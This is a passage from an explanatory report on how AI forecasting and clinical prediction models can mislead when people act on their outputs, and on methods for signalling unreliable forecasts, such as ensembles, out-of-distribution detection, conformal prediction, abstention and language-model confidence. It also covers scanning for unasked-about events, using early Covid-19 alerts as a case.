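The alarm works equally well in both columns, but hospital records would count the 60 prevented cases as false alarms. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the alarm raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the relative error was about 65% in the observed share of true alarms and about 40% in the observed sensitivity. A manager who trusted such figures might switch off an alarm that was saving people, because the cases it prevented made it look inaccurate.

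Retraining on these records can do more harm. The patients the alarm used to flag now have a 7% rate of shock, so a new model would rate their symptoms as far less dangerous. If it stopped flagging them, staff would stop treating them early and the shock cases would return. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn of the same problem with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so a model retrained on the results could badly underestimate the risk for similar women.

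Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai and colleagues simulated repeated use of such models with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after being retrained once. Acting on one model's predictions can also distort the data used to build another. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model to prevent kidney injury. A hospital that retrains a model to cope with an outside shift, such as a pandemic, therefore needs to know which patients it treated because of the old one.

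### Forecasts that people make come true

A wrong forecast can also look right because people acted on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients likely to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped.

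Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy or 20% without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.65. When radiotherapy is withheld from patients with fast-growing tumours, an additional one in five of them dies within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.75. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because withholding treatment widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

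Conversely, if doctors treat high-risk patients who previously got nothing, and the treatment works, the gap in outcomes between high- and low-risk patients narrows and the model's AUC falls. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain poor results such as those in the 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model. They also prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has had no effect on outcomes, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients for whom it made no difference.

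The evidence for harm consists of proofs, simulations and a hypothetical clinic. The proofs assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one. This evidence shows that a forecast's accuracy cannot establish that it is safe to use, but it does not show how often hospitals harm patients in this way.

Retraining can lock in a self-fulfilling forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients go without it and die, and the retrained model gives later transplant patients a 0% chance. The expected Brier score improves from about 0.08 to a perfect 0. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the model to the world, from steering, which moves the world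 towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A developer can't tell from the score alone which of the two has happened.

Something similar can happen in coma care without any AI. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that when doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies. Some of these patients would have died anyway, but the records don't distinguish them from any who might have survived, so doctors cannot find out which forecasts were mistaken.

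One remedy is a causal forecast for each possible treatment. In the cancer example, a doctor treating a fast-growing tumour would see 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it. For a slow-growing tumour, the forecast would be 70% either way. These forecasts make the right choice obvious, but developers ideally need data from randomised trials to produce them, because ordinary records may leave out an important factor.

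### Opponents who adapt

Smugglers, fraudsters and hostile armies can study the systems used to detect them and adapt. Suppose an advisor chooses which lorries to search and catches 90% of smugglers on a northern road but only 30% on a southern one. While 80% of smugglers use the northern road, it catches 78% overall. If they notice the difference and all switch to the southern road, it catches only 30%. An advisor that caught 60% on each road would look worse on the old records but would catch twice as many smugglers once they had adapted.

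Retraining the model may only send the smugglers back to the northern road. Perdomo and colleagues' stability guarantee holds only if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, and smugglers who all switch roads at once can violate that condition. Other researchers model what people gain by adapting. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) surveys this approach, which works better when analysts know what the opponent wants. That may be unclear early in a crisis.

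An opponent can also send misleading signals, for example by massing troops as a bluff. A planted news report may reach many language-model forecasters with little effort. Repeated false alarms can be just as effective, because people start to ignore alarms. To counter such deception, analysts can require confirmation from a source that is hard to fake, and border guards can search some lorries at random. Random searches also produce records from places where the advisor would not have sent anyone.

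### When many people get the same advice

Advice that is safe for one user may be dangerous when thousands follow it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be clear, so drivers take it and congest it. In an evacuation, the same mistake could trap people on the road.

Suppose 100 investment funds use advisors that each have a 5% chance of wrongly recommending a sale on a given day. If the errors are independent, about five funds sell, and the chance that 20 or more do is less than one in a million. If all the funds use the same model, there is a 5% chance that all 100 sell at once. The resulting fall in prices could prompt other advisors to recommend selling. Each advisor's error rate is 5% in both cases, so testing each one separately would not reveal the danger.

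A bank run shows how shared forecasts can produce a crisis. Suppose depositors stay calm if the forecast probability of failure is 20% or less, which leaves the bank with a 2% chance of failing. If the forecast is higher, they withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 90%. Forecasts of 2% and 90% would both be correct, so calibration gives no reason to prefer the one that makes failure less likely. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that predictions can shape events, match the results closely and still not be valuable.

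*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025), by the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, studies AI's role in such events. Some signs suggest that the conditions for them are in place. Mantic found that leading models can give very similar forecasts, and systems that copy market prices share any errors in those prices. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane told Hürriyet Daily News that customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions and that this is "probably already having a small impact" on markets. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen said that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. Both men sell forecasts, and neither claim shows that AI makes traders act alike. To test that, researchers would need to compare the trades of funds that use the same model with those of funds that do not.

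### Telling a prevented event from a false alarm

The most direct test is to hide the alarm for a random group of patients, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call a holdout set. These patients get the usual care, and their outcomes show how often the alarm would have been right. A hospital cannot simply study patients who received a score but no treatment, because they differ from the patients doctors chose to treat. Reweighting can sometimes correct for such differences. But Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that this fails when everyone above a fixed threshold gets treatment, because there are no comparable untreated patients.

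Patients in the holdout group may be harmed because they go without the alarm. In the septic shock example, hiding the alarm for 100 of the 1,000 patients would lead to about six cases that it would have prevented. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no holdout group can be less ethical, because an inaccurate model then harms everyone. They calculate that, under certain assumptions, the total harm grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients would mean only about four times the harm. Ansari and colleagues are more cautious, since withholding an alarm that has become standard care may put patients at risk. The case for withholding is strongest while doctors do not know whether the alarm helps. Chen and colleagues' method also uses data from the treated group, reweighted to resemble untreated patients, which could allow a smaller holdout group.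 Officials could hardly withhold flood warnings from randomly chosen villages.

Staggered introduction is easier to defend when a hospital system cannot install an alarm everywhere at once. The hospitals can draw lots to decide which wards start first, then compare them with those still waiting. Nobody loses an existing service, though patients on the later wards wait longer for a possible benefit. The comparison ends once every ward has the alarm. In a related design, the cluster-randomised trial, some randomly chosen wards or hospitals get the model and others do not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Both designs measure whether patients do better, but a poor result could mean that the alarm was wrong, that staff ignored it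 or that the treatment failed.

Recording interventions withholds nothing. Ansari and colleagues use the records, with an estimate of how well the treatment works, to calculate how many events the alarm prevented. The correction is

true share = observed share + (events prevented ÷ alarms)

In the septic shock example, 20/280 + 60/280 gives the correct 29%. In simulations, the corrected figures were close to the true ones, but the method currently handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a sepsis alarm that updates every 15 minutes. It also relies on the untestable assumption that the records include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. If the treatment had prevented nothing, the same correction would count 60 false alarms as successes, and patients would keep receiving a useless treatment.

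A single crisis has no comparison group. If a government warns of an attack, reinforces its border and sees no attack, the warning may have deterred the enemy or may have been wrong. Captured orders or later testimony might show which, but probably not before the government has to decide whether to believe the next warning.

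## Whether a system can tell that its forecast is unreliable

A sign, issued with the forecast, that it is less reliable than usual would help people who must act before the outcome is known. AI systems often fail without giving one. When the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms forecast Hurricane Lee badly, nothing in its output indicated a problem. Developers have four main ways to produce such a sign.

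| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Several forecasts of the same outcome | Their spread | Forecasts differ from each other about as much as they differ from the truth |
| Out-of-distribution detection | A new input and the training data | A score for how unusual the input is | The model's errors fall on inputs that look unusual |
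| Conformal prediction | A forecast and the model's errors on past cases | A range with a chosen chance of containing the outcome | Past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order was equally likely |
| Abstention | A forecast, a confidence score and a threshold | The forecast, or no forecast | Low scores mark the forecasts most likely to be wrong |

### When the members of an ensemble agree and are wrong

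The error of each forecast in an ensemble has two parts, one that all the members share and one of its own. The shared part cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from another, so the spread measures only the rest. Suppose ten models forecast a river's flow at between 480 and 520 cubic metres per second, and it reaches 800. The narrow spread does not reflect the error of about 300 that they have in common. Training on the same record makes such errors likely. If the record contains no flow above 600, for example, all ten models lack examples of larger flows.

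Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, compared forecast errors with the spread among the forecasts of ten copies of a neural network for 269 river catchments in western Canada. They trained the copies on data from 1980 to 2005, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. In tests on 2013–2022, errors were about twice the spread at ordinary flows, but 18 times the spread on the 603 occasions when a river's daily flow exceeded its maximum in the training data.

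The figure of 18 comes partly from selecting days by their outcome, and river gauges are also least accurate in extreme floods. When the researchers instead sorted days by forecast flow, which a user can see in advance, errors in the top tenth were 4.3 times the spread. On those days, an engineer who expected a typical error of 10 because the spread was 10 would still face errors of about 43.

The spread was much better at ranking forecasts by likely error than at estimating how large the errors would be. A wider spread usually meant a larger error, but high flows are hard to forecast, so ranking forecasts by the predicted flow alone worked nearly as well and the spread added little. Multiplying every spread by the same number would not make the spreads match the errors, because the errors grew faster than the spread.

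Different language models also tend to make similar errors. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, the average correlation between different models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions that closed before 2025 and 0.62 on questions from after June 2025, when the models could rely less on memory. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every model. Still, if the errors of *n* forecasts have a correlation of *r*, averaging the forecasts is only as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasts are equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasts. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading AI agents made similar predictions, and none of them beat the betting market.

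The spread also depends on how developers build the ensemble. Almeida and colleagues added different kinds of noise to the starting states of AI weather models. In one-day forecasts, the kind of noise explained 30–50% of the variation in spread for temperature, rain and wind, but less than 10% of the variation in accuracy. Two ensembles that are about equally accurate can therefore suggest very different levels of confidence.

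### Whether AI weather ensembles widen before extremes

In ordinary weather, the spread of the leading AI ensembles roughly matches their typical error. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) reports a spread of 89–97% of the typical error for FGN and 103–124% for GenCast, which makes GenCast's spread slightly too wide. Wessel and colleagues found that the spread of ECMWF's uncorrected physics-based ensemble was only 65–70% of its typical error for 2022 land temperatures at short lead times. The AI ensembles were well calibrated at most levels of spread, so a wide ensemble indicated a larger likely error. GenCast's widest ensembles, however, were slightly too narrow.

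An ensemble can also narrow around the wrong value as an event approaches. Four and a half days before London's record heat in July 2022, ECMWF's ensemble gave a forecast similar to those of the AI models. Closer to the day, its forecasts clustered below the temperature that occurred. A forecaster who took the narrowing as growing certainty would have trusted a forecast that was too low.

London is a single case, chosen because a record fell. A fairer test compares how often an ensemble forecasts records with how often they happen. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for heat that beat a place's record for the month by more than two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in that month's maximum. Two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble forecast such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred. Two AI ensembles, U-Cast and a small version of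 GenCast, forecast it 2.2 and 2.5 times as often as it occurred, while ArchesWeatherGen and the operational version of FGN forecast it about two-thirds as often as it occurred.

The AI ensembles therefore had no common tendency to ignore extreme heat, but the evidence is limited because only 28 cases went that far beyond the record, and several may have come from the same heatwave. Using a different reference dataset, a finer grid and a lower threshold, Wessel's team found that ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few heat records, the opposite fault. Van Velthoven's team warn that their reference data may put ECMWF's ensemble at a disadvantage.

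Other cases also show signs of too little spread. When Almeida's team made ensembles by adding noise, the rain forecasts for the August 2022 floods in Pakistan had somewhat less spread than ECMWF's. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) found too little spread in a group of AI climate models over the test period, but the sample was too small for the result to be statistically significant.

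### Why an unusual input is not the same as a wrong forecast

Out-of-distribution detection looks at the input instead of the forecasts. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average training case and allows for measurements that usually move together. For two measurements that are *a* and *b* standard deviations from normal and have a correlation of *r*, the distance *d* is given by

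*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose two gauges on the same river have a correlation of 0.8. If both read two standard deviations above their means, the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1, which is fairly ordinary. If one reads two standard deviations above its mean and the other reads two below, the distance is 6.3. The combination is unusual even though neither reading is remarkable alone. A landslide blocking the river between the gauges or a failed sensor might explain it.

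A forecast can be right even when the distance is large. A patient aged 103 may be far from anyone in a hospital's records and still have a typical case of sepsis. A forecast can also be wrong when the distance is small, as when a government starts using its usual troop movements as a bluff.

In the cyclone experiment, a check for unusually low pressure in the tropics would have flagged forecasts that began with a cyclone already stronger than any in the reduced training data. It would have missed forecasts that began a few days earlier, because the cyclone was still weak then and only its later strength was unprecedented.

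Other scores use the model's own output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used a classifier's highest probability as the score and treated a low value as a sign of an error or an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this confuses uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity of the input. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can be unsure which of them a blurred picture shows, even though both are familiar. It can also label an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

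One study tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, scores based on the classifiers' output also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Scores based on distances between a model's features have a related weakness, because a model learns only the features it needs for its task. For example, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn what separates cats from dogs. Using these distances to detect pictures of dogs gave an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

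More training data can even make disagreement between models a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs. The added data narrow the range of plausible models, so those models agree more, even on inputs unlike any in the data. The team showed this with an approximation that varied only the last layer of a network.

Developers can also train a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In these tests, this training helped when later unfamiliar inputs resembled the examples, but it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects in altered images. Larger models trained on more varied data did better but did not solve the problem.

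These experiments mostly concern image classifiers, and a flood model with a few well-understood inputs is easier to check. But the underlying difficulty is general, because developers can't calculate the chance that an input comes from a new situation without knowing what such inputs look like, and nobody knows that for a truly new situation.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a range around its next forecast. Suppose a model forecasts river levels. On nine past days that it was not trained on, its errors, in order of size, were 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 20 centimetres. A forecaster wants a range that contains the true level 80% of the time.

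If the ten days, including tomorrow, are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and so no larger than the eighth-smallest past error, 15 centimetres. If the model forecasts 300 centimetres, the range is 285 to 315. The method works with any model, but a poor model has larger errors and therefore a wider range.

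Nine past errors can support a range with at most 90% coverage, based on the largest error, 20 centimetres. A 99% range needs at least 99 past cases, which is a serious limit for rare events.

The 80% coverage is also an average over all days. If 5% of days have floods, a method that covers 82% of ordinary days and only 42% of flood days still reaches 80%. The guarantee no longer holds if tomorrow is not exchangeable with the past, for instance because a landslide has changed the river's course. Reweighting the past cases can restore the guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed.

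### Adjusting the range after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability. After each outcome, their method changes the error level it uses for the next range:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

Here *αₜ* is the current error level, *α* is the target and *γ* is the step size. The observed error, errₜ, is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers the error level, which widens the next range, and a success narrows the next range slightly.

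Suppose a river model has 99 past errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 centimetres. At an error level of 20%, the range extends 80 centimetres either side of the forecast, and at 12% it extends 88. The target is 20% and the step size is 0.1, so a miss lowers the error level by eight percentage points and a success raises it by two. The river then changes, and every forecast is off by 93 centimetres. For simplicity, the list of past errors stays fixed.

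| Day | Error level | Range either side of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80 cm | Miss |
| 2 | 12% | 88 cm | Miss |
| 3 | 4% | 96 cm | Inside |
| 4 | 6% | 94 cm | Inside |
| 5 | 8% | 92 cm | Miss |
| 6 | 0% | Unlimited | Inside |
| 7 | 2% | 98 cm | Inside |
| 8 | 4% | 96 cm | Inside |
| 9 | 6% | 94 cm | Inside |
| 10 | 8% | 92 cm | Miss |

The pattern of days 6 to 10 then repeats indefinitely, with one miss every five days, which is the target rate. The overall miss rate is 40% after ten days, 24% after 50 and 22% after 100. The method restored coverage on average, but it gave no protection on the first two days because it could not detect the change until the forecasts failed. On day 6 it achieved coverage with a range that included every possible level, which is useless to someone deciding whether to evacuate.

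Gibbs and Candès proved that after *T* forecasts the miss rate differs from the target by at most (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*)/(*Tγ*), whatever happens to the data. With their settings, a 10% target and a step size *γ* of 0.005, this bound is 181/*T*. Guaranteeing a miss rate within five percentage points of the target would therefore take about 3,600 forecasts, or more than 14 years of trading days. This is the worst case, and a larger step size reduces the number of forecasts needed but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

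In practice the method did much better. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and coverage stayed near 90% for all of them. The ordinary method failed badly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. But they averaged coverage over about two years of trading. A 90% target allows 50 misses in 500 days, and if all 50 came in the first ten weeks of a crash, the average would still be 90%. For this reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the method's guarantee weaker than the one exchangeability provides.

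The adjustment also requires outcomes to be known soon after the forecast. Stock volatility can be measured the next day, but a forecast of war within a year may not be possible to check until the year is over.

### Withholding doubtful forecasts

A system that abstains gives no forecast when its confidence score is below a threshold. Shashikumar and colleagues' sepsis model, for example, marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate. Developers choose the threshold using a sample of past cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to do this that accounts for chance variation in those cases.

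Suppose users will accept errors in up to 10% of answers. With a loose threshold, the system answers 700 of 1,000 past questions and gets 63 wrong, or 9%. With a stricter one, it answers 400 and gets 20 wrong, or 5%. The upper confidence bounds on the true error rates are about 11% and 7%, so only the stricter threshold is safely below 10%. The calculation holds only if future questions resemble the past ones.

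Abstention helps more when the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested this on factual questions, using models that do not reason at length before answering. GPT-4o, an older model, abstained on 65% of the questions it had answered correctly and 85% of those it had got wrong. This raised its accuracy from 64% to 80% but left it answering only 28% of the questions. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 14% of the questions it had answered correctly and 17% of those it had got wrong, which raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

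An alarm system must show a missing forecast differently from a forecast of low risk. Otherwise, a nurse who sees no flag may assume the patient is safe when the system has made no assessment and a person needs to review the case.

### Confidence statements by language models

A forecast of 60% shows uncertainty about the event, but not how much evidence supports the forecast. Developers can also ask a language model how confident it is in the forecast itself. The evidence is mixed on whether the answer is useful.

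*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found little connection between models' stated confidence and the Brier scores of their forecasts. Disagreement between repeated forecasts was more informative, but it distinguished poorly between the most uncertain cases. A separately trained calibrator, which predicts a spread of plausible probabilities for each question, tracked the forecast errors more consistently.

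Live football forecasts gave a better result. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup and state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The average Brier score improved from 0.620 in the least confident group of forecasts to 0.423 in the most confident. Some of this improvement may reflect one-sided matches, which are easy to recognise and easier to forecast. If so, the stated confidence adds little information beyond the forecast probabilities.

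A system's stated confidence can rank cases well and still be far too high. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model choose open mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of resolving each one. Its estimates averaged 62% over 87 problems, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The AUC was still 0.71, so the estimates would have helped someone decide which problems to give the model first. Platt scaling could correct the level of the estimates if the model were similarly overconfident in the future.

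*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small forecasting model that stated about 50% confidence and was right about 37% of the time. Increasing the randomness in how the model generated answers reduced the share that agreed from 66% to 30% but hardly changed its stated confidence, which was too high throughout. The paper treats this as part of a calibration problem, but accuracy hardly changed either, so lowering the confidence in step with the agreement would have been a mistake.

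Tests on questions with known answers also give mixed results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy overall, and a stronger one for models that reason before answering. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories stated more than 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. Users can't assume that right answers come with even higher confidence, since OpenAI's model stated about 98% on average and was right about 82% of the time.

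Stated confidence and disagreement between runs can also both fail to reveal an error. A model misled by an out-of-date report may state high confidence, and ten more runs that find the same report will agree.

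## Events that nobody thought to ask about

Confidence scores, ranges and refusals apply to questions that someone has already asked. Xu and colleagues define a forecast as the answer to a query that specifies the target, the date and the rule for settling the outcome, and exclude commentary that nobody can score. A system that only answers such queries can't anticipate an event nobody has asked about, however accurate it is. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* also argues that forecasting "barely touches the process that determines what questions to ask".

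Developers can widen the search by looking for departures from normal, by scanning news and reports for early signs, or by having a language model list possible events and estimate how likely each one is.

### Departures from normal

Anomaly detection starts with a measurement, such as the number of pneumonia patients a hospital sees each week. A program works out the normal level and the usual variation from past records, then raises an alarm when a new count is too far from the normal level, given that variation. Similar calculations produce the scores that flag unusual inputs to a model, but here the user wants to find the unusual reading.

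Suppose a hospital normally sees 20 pneumonia patients a week. If they fall ill independently, chance alone would produce a week with 35 or more about once in 13 years. A week with 38 patients is therefore worth investigating, but the count alone does not show whether the cause is a new virus, an early flu season, a closed clinic nearby or a change in how doctors record diagnoses.

This alarm works even for a virus nobody has imagined, but someone has to choose what to count and over what area. On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, reported 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. At the hospital in the example, 27 extra patients in a week would stand out immediately. In a city with 1,000 cases a week, the standard deviation would be at least 32, so 27 extra patients would be within the ordinary variation.

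Counting in more detail produces more false alarms. A health service that tracks 50 symptoms at 1,000 hospitals has 50,000 counts to check, and if each behaves like the one in the example, about 75 will cross the threshold by chance every week. Seasonal changes in real counts worsen the problem. Analysts can wait for a second sign, such as a similar rise at a neighbouring hospital, but waiting leaves less time to respond.

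### What outbreak scanners found in December 2019

Scanning is a search for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a possible change. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) warns that a weak signal may be either noise or a "blip", meaning a real but brief change of little importance. It suggests that chatbots could supplement human judgment on questions such as whether a surge in online searches about conjunctivitis matters for public health.

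Outbreak surveillance has used scanning since the 1990s. ProMED, launched in 1994, relies on human editors and a worldwide network of experts. HealthMap, from Boston Children's Hospital, and PADI-web, a French system for animal diseases, automatically collect news articles that mention known diseases or symptoms. The Canadian company BlueDot also uses airline data. The World Health Organization (WHO) gathers reports through the Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) platform.

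*Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compares when ProMED, HealthMap and PADI-web first detected Covid-19. WHO's *Milestone COVID-19 emerged five years ago* and Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021) describe what WHO did next.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2019 | The earliest patient in the first clinical study falls ill |
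| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals an urgent notice |
| 31 December (Wuhan time) | The commission reports 27 cases; ProMED, HealthMap, PADI-web and BlueDot flag the cluster; WHO sees both the commission's notice and ProMED's report |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO activates its emergency systems |
| 4 January | WHO informs the world |
| 9 January | Officials identify the new coronavirus |
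| 9–12 January | WHO publishes guidance for countries |
| 21 January | WHO says there is evidence that the virus passes between people |

Valentin and colleagues credit ProMED with a one-day lead over the other two systems and attribute it to local experts. Much of that lead probably reflects a difference in time zones. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) is stamped 23:59 on 30 December, but its source was a machine-translated story from the Chinese site Sina. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Who Knew What When*, that story followed a reporter's call to a Wuhan hotline on the morning of 31 December. ProMED's parent organisation is in Massachusetts. If the stamp gives the time there, the post went out at about 1pm on 31 December in Wuhan, and ProMED was ahead by hours at most.

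BlueDot's lead over official warnings also looks smaller when the dates are checked. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring* says the company flagged the cluster a week before official alerts. *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI* says it gave its warning about a week before officials acknowledged a new coronavirus, which is a different milestone. *An Analysis of Body Language of Patients Using Artificial Intelligence* dates the alert to 31 December and calls much of the press coverage exaggerated. An alert on that date came nine days before officials identified the virus, but on the same day as Wuhan's public notice.

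All these systems found text written because doctors in Wuhan had already noticed something odd. By then the first patient had been ill for a month. Scanning can get the first written report to readers abroad sooner, which helps when a government is slow to share news, but it can't find an outbreak that nobody has written about. It also depends on what journalists choose to cover. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Preparing for a future of interconnected shocks* notes that an earthquake may get little attention if it strikes during an election week.

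The scanners found a disease that had no name. Of 275 relevant articles that PADI-web collected by 26 January, 54.5% came from searches for symptoms and the rest from searches for named animal diseases, often because journalists compared the illness with bird flu or reported that officials had ruled bird flu out. Before officials identified the virus, 29% of the terms for the illness were words such as "mystery" and "unknown". Valentin and colleagues suggest adding these words to the searches, which would be a simple way to look for things that don't yet have a name.

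The first alerts included no estimate of how likely a pandemic was. ProMED's post was a request for information, and its follow-up on 8 January, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2020), still described the illness as undiagnosed. Researchers used BlueDot's data to list the top 20 destinations for travellers leaving Wuhan, which helped turn the alert into a question that could be modelled.

The longest delay came after the first alerts, when three weeks passed before WHO stated that the virus was spreading between people. A scanner that was a few hours faster would have made little difference. The Independent Panel that reviewed the response concluded that there was "potential for early signs to have been acted on more rapidly", according to TerraDaily's *WHO, China could have acted faster on pandemic*.

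### Having a language model write the questions

A language model can read recent news, list events that might follow, merge duplicates, and turn each remaining event into a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it. A forecaster then estimates the probability of each, and a person reviews those that are reasonably likely and serious.

In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic co-founder Toby Shevlane says that the most advanced models can already write their own questions and assign probabilities. Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. The article gives no test results, so it is unclear whether the scenarios included anything important that customers would otherwise have missed.

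Choosing which events to ask about is now harder than writing usable questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had FutureSearch's agents write 1,499 questions. They estimate that about 96% were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than Metaculus's, and that the agents later resolved them with about 95% accuracy. Neither figure measures whether the questions covered the most important events.

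The source of a benchmark's questions limits which events it can cover. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) has 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. Agents wrote 254 of them from calendars and news of pending events, and the rest came from Polymarket. The benchmark deliberately keeps events that many people follow, which is sensible for testing forecasters but excludes unlisted events. Questions drawn from published news, like those in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, can include surprises, but only after they have happened.

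Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, trained small models to suggest many outcomes instead of the single most likely one. The training rewarded suggestions that were close to what happened and different from each other. In one test, a list of ten suggestions included the real outcome 8.6% of the time, and 16 such lists together included it 30% of the time. If each list had an independent 8.6% chance of including the real outcome, 16 lists would have included it 76% of the time. Either the later lists mostly repeated earlier suggestions, or the model could not generate some outcomes however many lists it produced.

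When training rewarded only closeness to the real outcome, a single list did better, at 11.8%, but 16 lists reached only 25.7%. Fewer than 1% of the suggestions were both valid and distinct. Training a model for accuracy can therefore make it worse at generating alternatives. The test was also easier than a search for unlisted events, because each case included a question that pointed the model to the right subject.

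In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems could recognise early research ideas that later became important. They took 25 topics in AI that were well established by 2024 and identified 66 earlier lines of research that had started small and grown quickly. Systems had to name these lines using evidence from before 2024. The best system's ten most confident guesses in each category covered only 18.5% of the lines. Many guesses were too broad or concerned a neighbouring problem.

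More searching helped only up to a point. One agent covered 6.6% of the signals without search, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of search, and 10.4% with no limit. Real foresight would be harder than this test, because the researchers told the systems which topics would matter and some of the models had training data from after 2023.

### Why success is hard to measure

Evaluators of ordinary forecasts can count the failures because they have a complete list of questions. No such list exists for events that nobody asked about, so Zhou and colleagues had to build one, and it was probably incomplete. They sampled 100 of the systems' guesses that matched nothing on the list. One annotator judged 57% of them to be plausible signals, and the other judged 49%. The systems' true accuracy is unclear because a plausible idea may still have led to nothing.

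A method that ecologists use to count animals could give a rough estimate of how many events scanners miss. Suppose one scanner flags 40 of a year's important surprises, another flags 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second scanner flagged 30% of the first one's surprises. If it also flagged 30% of the rest, there were about 100 surprises. Together the scanners flagged 58, so both missed about 42. Scanners that use the same news sources will overlap more, which makes this estimate too low.

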